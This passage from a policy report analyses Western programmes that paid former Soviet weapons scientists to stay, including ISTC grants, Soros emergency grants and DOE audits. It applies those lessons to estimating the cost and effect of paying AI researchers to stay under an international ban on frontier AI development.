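A brain drain did follow the Soviet collapse. The National Academies cite an estimate that Russia's institutes employed close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991 and 650,000 to 750,000 by 1994. Many leading scientists took top posts in the United States and Europe, and thousands of others gave up science (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). Ganguli studied more than 15,000 Russian scientists in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* and found that those who emigrated to the West were younger and more productive than those who stayed. Much of the talent therefore went to the countries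 that were trying to stop weapons from spreading.

The United States even encouraged some of this emigration. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other advanced defence technology, without requiring a job offer. All 750 visas would have covered between 1 and 2.5 percent of the senior weapons scientists. A visa also did not guarantee work. Eisner's *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists* described former military researchers who had reached the United States and were still looking for research jobs.

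### How the International Science and Technology Center worked

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began funding projects in 1994, and a similar centre in Kyiv did so a year later. Both paid teams of former weapons scientists for peaceful research, such as developing cancer drugs or making nuclear reactors safer.

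A team first sent its proposal to its own government, which had to approve the project and certify which members were senior weapons scientists. The centre then passed the proposal to the funding countries. The US State Department led reviews of each proposal's scientific merit, fit with American policy and possible military uses. Officials rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, for example, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also recommended against US funding for projects in which fewer than half of the scientists were former senior weapons scientists, unless another donor shared the cost. Money was also short, and of the 148 proposals for one meeting in March 2001, 92 met the American criteria but only 31 received funding.

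This procedure gave the host government a veto. The Soviet Union had hidden nearly 50 biological weapons institutes and plants behind civilian organisations and had run five military facilities as well, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. By 2001, four institutes under the Russian defence ministry had not submitted any proposals. American officials could not reach the scientists there, who were among the ones they most wanted to employ.

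The centres paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, directly into their bank accounts. The average wage in Russia was about $4 a day, so 50 days of grant work paid about as much as a year in an ordinary job. Almost half of the 6,544 senior scientists on State Department projects in 2000 worked 50 days or fewer, and only 3 percent worked 200 or more. The grants could greatly raise a family's income while leaving most of the scientist's year free for other work.

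Staff from the centres visited each project at least once, interviewed scientists in private and compared their timesheets with financial reports. Outside auditors also checked a sample of projects. At the Kyiv centre, the worst violation staff reported was by a scientist who charged for time spent in hospital and later repaid the money. But the institutes got 20 to 35 days' notice of visits, and the auditors could not ask what scientists did on days they were not working on a project. The agreements also let Russian scientists continue their nuclear weapons research.

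By March 2001, donors had put a total of $328.5 million into projects at the two centres, which had employed about 21,000 senior scientists. That is roughly $15,600 per senior scientist, including equipment and junior colleagues' pay. Anthropic spends about as much on an average employee in five days, so a similar programme for AI experts would cost far more per person.

Russia eventually decided to leave the ISTC. Its officials had long disliked the centre's tax-free status and worried that foreigners were using it to spy, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. They also thought the centre had finished its work, because most Soviet-era weapons scientists had died or retired and Russia was spending more on science. Russian scientists still strongly supported the centre, but it needed the government's consent to operate in Russia.

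### What scientists said they would do

The best-known evidence that the grants worked comes from a survey by Deborah Ball, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, of the University of Wisconsin. They wrote in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, that they had seen no evidence that the Western programmes were effective, and they tried to provide some in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005).

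Researchers surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. The researchers also asked whether the scientists would consider a one-year job in their profession in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, according to the White House budget office's 2004 review of the programme, *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*.

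| Group | Would consider working in one of the four countries |
|---|---|
| All scientists surveyed | 21% |
| Recipients of Western grants | 12% |
| Scientists without a Western grant | 25% |

The figures are slightly inconsistent. If half of the scientists had grants, the overall figure should be 18.5 percent, the average of 12 and 25, instead of 21. The rows may therefore come from slightly different questions or groups. With about 300 people in each group, the gap between recipients and the others is still unlikely to be due to chance.

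Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing as the rest. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and 61 percent said Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more civilian work.

The grants did not go to people at random, however. A scientist who enjoys working with Americans is more likely to apply for their money and probably less likely to consider North Korea, with or without a grant. Recipients of Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants, so the gap cannot simply reflect an ability to win funding, but it could reflect an interest in the West. Failed applicants would be a better comparison group because they had wanted Western money too, but there were only about 70 of them, and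 the 25 percent figure combines them with people who had never applied.

The ISTC programme also paid for the survey, and the State Department needed evidence that its spending worked. Ball's laboratory took part in a related American programme. Grant recipients may have been reluctant to tell researchers connected with their funders that they would work in Iraq, though this does not show that the results are wrong.

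The survey also missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons, because Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. According to RFE/RL (2001), the Russian social scientist Valentin Tikhonov got into eight cities still closed to Western scholars, five that built nuclear weapons and three that made missiles. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month and 58 percent of experts had taken second jobs, according to Tikhonov's study for the Carnegie Endowment (2001). Yet only 14 percent of experts said they would like to work outside Russia, and 6 percent were interested in moving "any place at all". Tikhonov's questions differed from Ball and Gerber's, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but his findings suggest that most people in the nuclear cities did not want to emigrate even when they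 were very poor.

### A stronger test of emergency grants

Ina Ganguli's research on emergency grants comes closer to an experiment. In 1993 the financier George Soros's International Science Foundation gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 basic scientists in the former Soviet Union. Applicants qualified if they had published at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988, and nobody judged the quality of their plans.

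The rule created two very similar groups. A scientist whose three most recent papers appeared in 1988, 1991 and 1992 could get the grant, while one whose papers appeared in 1987, 1991 and 1992 could not. Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, compared people on either side of this line, a method known as regression discontinuity. Not everyone who qualified applied, and some people who seemed not to qualify were on the list of recipients, so the calculation has to allow for this:

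effect of a grant = jump in the outcome at the line ÷ jump in the share of people with a grant

Scientists just above the grant cutoff published about 0.4 more papers from 1994 to 1997 than those just below it, and were about 15 percentage points more likely to have a grant. That implies about 2.6 extra papers per grant. Ganguli's main estimate, which adjusts for career length, is 1.9 extra papers, compared with an average of 1.7 papers for scientists who just missed the cutoff. Small grants during the crisis also kept many people in science, raising the chance that a recipient was still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by about 41 percentage points, from a base of 50 percent.

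The effect on emigration is much less certain, and Ganguli found no statistically clear effect across the whole sample. Among scientists in Moscow, a grant seemed to cut emigration by 32 percentage points. Grants may have reduced emigration there, but not by that much. Only 10 percent of the scientists who just missed the cutoff for a grant and kept publishing later emigrated. About 41 percent of those who missed the cutoff lived in Moscow, so even if every emigrant had come from there, the city's emigration rate would have been only about a quarter. The estimate may be so large because it divides the difference in emigration by a small jump in the share of scientists with a grant, which magnifies chance differences.

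Some grants may even have helped people leave. The foundation gave another $1,000 each to the research teams of about 2,000 of the most cited scientists. The leaders of these teams were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate than similar scientists whose teams received nothing. Ganguli suggests that the money kept their research going, which improved their chances of getting a job abroad. This comparison is weaker than the one for the $500 grants because it relies on matching scientists by their recorded characteristics. Still, experts whose work keeps them at the front of their field will remain attractive to foreign employers.

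Ganguli counted scientists as emigrants only if they published with a foreign address, so the study mostly measured moves to ordinary universities and institutes and could not detect a scientist who went to a secret weapons laboratory. It also left out everyone who stopped publishing, and the grants affected who stopped. The abstract of the final article, Ganguli (2017), reports large effects on publishing and on staying in science but does not mention emigration. The study is strong evidence that grants can keep experts in their profession but weak evidence that grants keep them in their country.

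### Who received the money

The US Energy Department ran a related programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paid former weapons scientists and tried to find them permanent jobs with private companies. By April 2007 the department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 people and created 2,790 lasting jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit that examined payment records from 97 projects, found that 54 percent of the 6,453 people paid had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million in payments. The people paid also included 972 who were born in 1970 or later, some of them also in the 54 percent, who were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

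The department often did not know whom it was paying. For a project on straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, it reviewed the backgrounds of 18 people, but the programme later paid 24, only five of whom were on the original list. A project to find new biologically active compounds grew from 27 people to 152. The auditors also could not confirm many of the jobs that projects were reported to have created. One Russian institute had supposedly created 350 jobs, but its officials could account for only 160, most of them part-time.

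The 54 percent figure for participants without weapons experience may be somewhat too high. Participants declared their own experience, and the Russian and Ukrainian governments increasingly objected to the question, so some weapons scientists may have kept quiet. More than 2,900 participants did claim relevant experience, and the money may have influenced whether they stayed. But the programme could not identify the scientists it most needed to keep, so it cannot show that it kept them.

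Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors interviewed said the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, some of whom might otherwise have emigrated to the West. So the money may have reduced emigration mainly to countries that posed no danger, while helping Russian weapons institutes stay open. Jasinski notes in *Nonproliferation Assistance to Russia and the New Independent States* that American critics had long worried that such aid might indirectly pay for Russia's new weapons.

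Programme managers had reasons to favour scientists who were unlikely to leave. A short research contract was easier to provide than a permanent job, and Congress wanted to see large numbers of scientists taking part. According to the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, the American programmes could report that they had "engaged" tens of thousands of experts, but they never created more than a few thousand new jobs. Short contracts suited younger scientists who expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex. Older specialists who had lost their income and had few skills that private employers wanted were a greater risk, but they were harder to help.

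The new work was also sometimes a poor match for the scientists' skills. When the US Defense Department tried to convert Russian weapons plants, many of its commercial partners made simple consumer goods. One scientist said it was like asking nuclear weapons designers from Los Alamos to make baby diapers.

The Energy Department accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but denied that it needed to reassess the whole programme. Scheinman (2008) told Congress for the department that the audit raised important questions, but that preventing the spread of weapons expertise had long been American policy. The department had agreed to improve its measure of how many weapons scientists had found new work, but a later GAO audit found that it had dropped the measure.

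### Scientists who did go

Eight years after the Soviet collapse, nobody had confirmed a large-scale emigration of weapons scientists to the countries that worried Western governments. *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (Parrish and Robinson, 2000) describes reports of individual cases. Russia's security service said that two air-defence missile firms had used false documents to send employees to Iran despite travel restrictions. Chinese sources reported that Ukrainian missile experts had helped North Korea with a test launch in August 1998, and Russian sources said that other Ukrainians were helping China put several warheads on one missile. These sources all had political interests, and the Russian and Chinese accounts of Ukrainians may be wrong. A state that hired foreign weapons experts would try to hide them, so the true number is probably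 higher than the known cases suggest.

Far fewer weapons scientists seem to have gone to Ball and Gerber's four countries than said they would consider a job there. If a fifth of the 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists had been willing to consider one, that would have been 6,000 to 15,000 people. Considering a job is much easier than taking one, especially in a place like North Korea.

Parrish and Robinson attribute the lack of a confirmed exodus at least partly to the Western grants, though ISTC officials admitted to them that this was difficult to prove. GAO (2001) told Congress that it was also difficult to show that the American programmes were preventing the spread of expertise. The timing of the payments is another reason to doubt the grants' effect. The table shows how many senior scientists worked on projects that the State Department funded through the two centres.

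| Year | Senior scientists |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 114 |
| 1995 | 333 |
| 1996 | 1,792 |
| 1997 | 3,705 |
| 1998 | 5,187 |
| 1999 | 6,824 |
| 2000 | 6,544 |

In 1995, these projects employed at most about 1 percent of senior weapons scientists. Europe and Japan were paying others, and some scientists may have stayed because they expected a grant soon. But most scientists stayed in Russia between 1992 and 1995, even though they were poor and most had no Western support, so something other than money must have been the main reason they stayed.

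Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in a briefing for the research organisation RAND, argue that a simple model in which poor scientists meet rich buyers leaves out the barriers and disincentives that kept the number of cases low. Russia's travel restrictions were one barrier, since the missile firms had to forge documents to evade them. The hosts were also unattractive. Russian biologists did not much want to work in the Middle East, partly because of old prejudices against Muslims and partly because research there was less advanced, according to the National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000). A host with good laboratories and pleasant cities might have recruited many more scientists.

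The likely hosts for AI experts under a development ban would differ from those for Soviet weapons scientists. If the only noncompliant states were poor and isolated, most AI experts would probably stay with or without grants, as most Soviet scientists did. If Singapore or the United Arab Emirates stayed outside the ban, the Soviet record would be much less reassuring.

### Teaching foreign specialists at home

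By the late 1990s, scientists were also passing on weapons knowledge without emigrating, which Parrish and Robinson call "brain drain through training". Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg ran a programme for Iranian students, who the United States said were learning missile technology. After repeated American protests, the Russian government closed the programme in July 1998, citing national security. Western sources made similar accusations against Bauman Moscow State Technical University. Researchers from Parrish and Robinson's institute spoke to its teachers in September 1999 and found that they understood little about preventing the spread of weapons.

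Training a foreign country's students can help its programme more than one emigrant can. A professor can teach dozens of students, who then go home, speak the local language and are likely to stay. Egypt's missile programme had few Egyptians who could take over when its senior Germans left.

The Western grants did little to stop weapons technology from leaking through teaching. The programmes mostly ignored technical universities, although Parrish and Robinson thought these had become one of the main sources of leaks. A scientist could also receive a grant for 50 days of civilian research and teach missile design for the rest of the year, because neither the centres that awarded the grants nor their auditors could ask how the scientist spent the remaining time.

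AI experts could teach even more easily, since they can supervise a student in another country by video. The duty not to assist in Scher and colleagues' draft covers teaching, but a university lecturer may not know which students come from a prohibited project. A coalition that paid experts to stay would therefore need to write limits on teaching into the contract. It would also need the right to ask about work done outside the funded project, a right the ISTC never had.

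## What it would take to keep AI researchers

Soviet scientists were so poor in the early 1990s that Western donors could help thousands of them for little money. AI researchers, by contrast, are among the best-paid employees in the world. Under a development ban, they would lose income, much of the value of their company shares, and work that many of them love. A coalition could replace the income fairly easily and part of the share value, but hardly any of the work.

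### What researchers earn and own

Anthropic's average employee cost the company $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year, in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that stock awards made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion in employee costs. The remaining $600 million went on salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, or roughly $450,000 a year for each employee. At OpenAI, stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million across some 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Some OpenAI researchers and engineers also received one-time bonuses of several million dollars, according to CTech.

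An AI researcher's equity can be worth far more than a year's pay. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 when it went public in November 2026, which made its employees' holdings worth about $232 billion, or an average of $44 million each, according to Fore's *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (2026). At least 400 early employees had $100 million or more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains that the total covers 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. The total is a gross figure, because employees have to pay for the shares they hold under option and pay tax on their gains. They also often have to stay for years before they own an award outright.

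If China joined the ban, the coalition would also have to keep Chinese researchers. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that a few people on each company's model team receive more than 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million), another 10 to 20 at each large company receive more than 10 million, and ordinary researchers receive 2 to 3 million ($280,000 to $420,000). ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts elite pay at up to 20 million yuan, so the highest figures are uncertain.

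A coalition might not have to match any of this. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies set top researchers' pay by what they would lose if a rival hired them, and that the premium would shrink once the race ended. A ban would end the race inside the coalition, and the coalition's programme would then have to compete with the host state's offer, which might be much lower than an expert's old pay.

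### Jobs and salaries

The funded placements that the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes would appeal to people who want a career and colleagues. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also create some suitable jobs. The coalition's technical body would need inspectors, auditors, people to decide which research is prohibited, and engineers to develop better ways of checking what chips are doing. This work requires many of the same skills as building models, and some of the problems are unsolved. But inspectors would see other laboratories' methods, so any who later defected would take that knowledge abroad as well as their own.

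Placements could fail if the work is dull or too junior, so senior experts would need a team and a budget as well as a post. Experts may also care who they work with. 凤凰网's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026) summarises a Business Insider report on Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. The report says pay is the easiest part of hiring top AI staff, who may get several huge offers at once and choose between them by mission and team. Cursor sets up a private chat channel for each important candidate, and it bought an unusual stringed instrument for one who had trained as a violinist. This is a company's flattering account of its own hiring, but it suggests a coalition would do better to move whole teams into permitted work than to place people one at a time.

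Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades, and it would have no set end date, so a two-year grant would give a 30-year-old researcher little reason to leave the field. Placements would have to be closer to tenured careers than to the short contracts that Soviet scientists received.

Some funded researchers would also discover better training methods by accident. The draft requires each state to set up a secure channel for reporting such discoveries. Researchers would be more likely to use it if they knew that reporting a discovery would not end their project's funding.

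A government could start replacing researchers' salaries before it had found suitable work for thousands of people. The payments would help most with mortgages and school fees, so they would suit ordinary staff better than early employees with large fortunes. But they would leave people idle, which is why salary replacement makes more sense as temporary support until a placement is found than as a permanent arrangement.

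### Compensation for lost shares

Experts may resent losing their shares more than losing their salary, because they already think of the shares as theirs. How much value the shares would lose is hard to predict. Anthropic's would probably keep some of theirs, because the draft would let companies keep running existing models, and Kabir reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

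If we assume that share prices halve and that 5,000 technical staff across all the leading companies hold as much stock as Anthropic's average employee, they would together lose roughly $110 billion. If the coalition replaced a tenth of that loss, which is also an assumption, it would pay $11 billion, or $2.2 million per person.

If a coalition paid experts their full compensation at once, they could use the money to leave. AI companies deal with the same problem by handing over shares in stages, so that anyone who quits loses the rest. A coalition could similarly pay $220,000 a year for ten years to people who obeyed the do-not-assist duty. Even so, governments would struggle to explain to voters why they were compensating multimillionaires for giving up work they had just called a threat to humanity.

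Compensation from a coalition would also matter less to experts as they sold their shares, and so would a salary from a host state. Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore. An average employee who sold all of that at the offer price would have almost $20 million before tax.

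### Supervised computing

The MIRI team wants to offer states access to the coalition's computing clusters as a reward for joining. The coalition could also offer access to individual researchers, which would appeal to those who mainly want to work with large models. They could study existing models and, with approval, train new ones up to the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Giving 500 leading experts the use of 16 H100s each would cost about $140 million a year, assuming a rent of $2 an hour per chip.

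Access to computing for monitored runs would do little for researchers who want to invent training methods, because a new method would not be on the list of approved techniques. Access also keeps experts' skills up to date, which makes them more attractive to foreign employers. For the same reason, the larger grants to leading Soviet research teams may have helped some team leaders emigrate.

### Residence for foreign staff

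Many foreign experts need a job to keep their right to stay. In the United States, someone on an H-1B work visa normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave. A ban that closed laboratories could therefore push out experts who wanted to stay, including some from countries that had refused to join the ban.

Giving these experts and their families permanent residence, with the right to work for any employer, would solve this at almost no cost. The United States did something similar for Soviet weapons scientists in 1992. Residence would not keep people who wanted to go home, and it could backfire if officials put applicants from noncompliant states through years of suspicious questioning. It also would not protect parents and siblings in the host state, whose government could threaten them to put pressure on an expert abroad.

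### Rewards and asylum for informants

Article X of the draft promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Anyone who in good faith gave credible information about a violation, even one still being planned, would qualify, and confidentiality agreements could not prevent reporting. The coalition's technical body could accept anonymous reports. Scher and colleagues also suggest financial incentives but do not give an amount.

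Rewards for reporting illegal offers could make foreign recruitment risky, since any expert the host state's recruiters approached might report them for the money. Asylum would help engineers who already worked on a secret project and wanted to leave, especially citizens of the host state who had nowhere else to go.

An American engineer on the same project would instead need a promise of immunity. They could already return to the United States, but they might be prosecuted there for the work they wanted to report. The draft forbids states to prosecute informants in retaliation for a disclosure, but it does not clearly protect them from prosecution for their own prohibited research. Without immunity, the people who knew most about a foreign project would risk the most by reporting it.

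Rewards also bring false accusations, and AI research is a small field with many rivalries. The good-faith rule would do more to prevent deliberate lies than honest mistakes. A very large reward might tempt someone to join a project in order to report it, or to delay reporting until the project had grown and the information was worth more. Paying most for early reports would reduce the incentive to wait.

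### A way back

Some emigrants would regret leaving, perhaps because the host country stopped paying them or had fewer chips than it had promised. West German job offers seem to have helped bring rocket scientists home from Egypt. A coalition could offer its emigrants jobs and immunity from prosecution.

The coalition could discourage experts from trying the foreign job first by giving returning experts immunity only if they fully described their work abroad, and by paying them less than colleagues who had never left. Their accounts would also be valuable, because a secret laboratory is hard to observe from outside. The coalition would still have to consider that the host state might have sent some of them back as spies.

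### What it would cost

The example below assumes a technical staff of 5,000, of whom 500 core experts matter most. Estimates of the core group's size vary. A recruiter quoted by 华尔街见闻 thinks about 200 people in China alone could lead a large pretraining run, which is more than David Luan would trust with a frontier model worldwide.

The last column compares the yearly cost for all 5,000 with capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, expects that spending to exceed $720 billion in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five companies.

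| Assumed yearly payment per person | 500 core experts | 5,000 staff | Share of $720 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 (Anthropic's average cost without stock) | $225 million | $2.25 billion | 0.3% |
| $1.28 million (Anthropic's average cost with stock) | $640 million | $6.4 billion | 0.9% |
| $10 million | $5 billion | $50 billion | 7% |

At Anthropic's full average cost, paying all 5,000 people for a year would cost $6.4 billion, a little over three days of the four companies' capital spending. That is small by the industry's standards, but companies spend on data centres because they expect a profit, and much of that spending would stop under a ban. Taxpayers would have to fund the programme, perhaps for a long time. Twenty years of payments would cost $128 billion.

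### How many people it might keep

The chain of four links that leads to the loss of an expert can be written as a formula. If N is the number of experts in a group, and w, c, h and m are the shares that want to go, can go, get a good enough offer and have the means to work there, then:

people working for the host = N × w × c × h × m

All the shares in this table are assumptions, for the first five years of a ban without a programme.

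| Link | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Want to go (w) | 8% | 20% |
| Can go (c) | 50% | 80% |
| Get a good enough offer (h): core experts | 80% | 100% |
| Get a good enough offer (h): other staff | 40% | 50% |
| Have the means to work there (m) | 25% | 50% |

We also assume that a programme halves the share of other staff who want to leave, but cuts it by only a quarter among core experts, because they are more likely to care about the banned work itself. Ball and Gerber's survey of Russian scientists found a gap about as large as this halving between grant recipients and other scientists, though that gap probably overstates the grants' effect.

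| People working for the host | Low, no programme | Low, with programme | High, no programme | High, with programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 core experts | 4 | 3 | 40 | 30 |
| 4,500 other staff | 18 | 9 | 180 | 90 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 220 | 120 |

The programme would prevent 10 departures on the low assumptions and 100 on the high ones. At $6.4 billion a year for five years, each departure prevented would cost $3.2 billion or $320 million. The programme's value therefore depends heavily on the share of experts who would want to leave, which nobody knows.

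Paying only the 500 core experts at the same rate would cost a tenth as much and, under the high assumptions, would still keep 10 of them from leaving. The larger programme would keep another 90 people who would be useful to a host country, though some could do little without experienced leaders.

On the high assumptions, halving the share of emigrants who have the means to work would cut the total from 220 to 110 without paying anyone. It would also cut the number of core experts from 40 to 20, whereas the programme only cuts it to 30. Limits on chips could therefore do more than payments, at least if the host does not already have a large stock. Using both would cut the total to 60 on the same assumptions.

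### Objections to paying experts

The coalition would lose to a rich host in a contest over money alone, because the host would pay only the experts it wanted, while the coalition would have to pay everyone on its list. If each had $5 billion a year, the coalition could give 500 experts $10 million apiece, and the host could give 20 experts $250 million apiece.

Some evidence suggests that money alone does not keep top researchers for long. According to Kabir, one researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after a year. 宁 cites data showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. In the same data, the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers was only 0.8 years, but this mostly reflects growth. Its research staff grew by about 150 percent, so at least 60 percent of them must have joined within the year. Meta's turnover is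 better evidence, though people who left could find another frontier job nearby. A restricted expert could find one only in a noncompliant state, and might stay there longer for lack of anywhere else to go.

Critics could also object that payments reward people who threaten to leave. If the coalition matched foreign offers, every expert would have a reason to seek one, and the interviews alone could do damage. According to 华尔街见闻, job interviews have become the most common way for technical details to leak between Chinese AI companies, because candidates describe how their teams work. A host state could learn a good deal from interviewing fifty experts, even if it hired none of them. The coalition would do better to set payments by role and past work before the ban began, and then refuse to raise them. It would lose a few people whom a higher payment might have kept, but the rest would have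 less reason to talk to foreign recruiters.

Deciding whom to pay would be easier than it was for Soviet weapons scientists, some of whom had secret employers, because AI companies have payroll and share records. Job changes would complicate the task. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which develops its main models, in about a year, and roughly 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews. Others who left large Chinese companies started businesses or went into traditional industries, so a list of current staff at AI laboratories would miss them. A coalition would need several years of employment records and a way for people it had missed to apply.

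Such a list would also include people who knew little of use to a host, as the American programmes for Soviet scientists did. If 1,000 of the 5,000 people did not belong on the list, paying them $450,000 each a year would waste $450 million annually. The coalition could tolerate some of this waste, because missing one person who could lead a foreign project might do it much more harm. It should therefore include doubtful cases in the basic payments and check more carefully before offering anyone a senior post.

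Payments would be least effective at keeping researchers who want to build the banned systems. Some of them might stay for hard technical work on verification, or for a well-equipped laboratory for permitted research. To limit what the others could do abroad, the coalition would have to rely on the do-not-assist duty and on keeping chips away from the host state.
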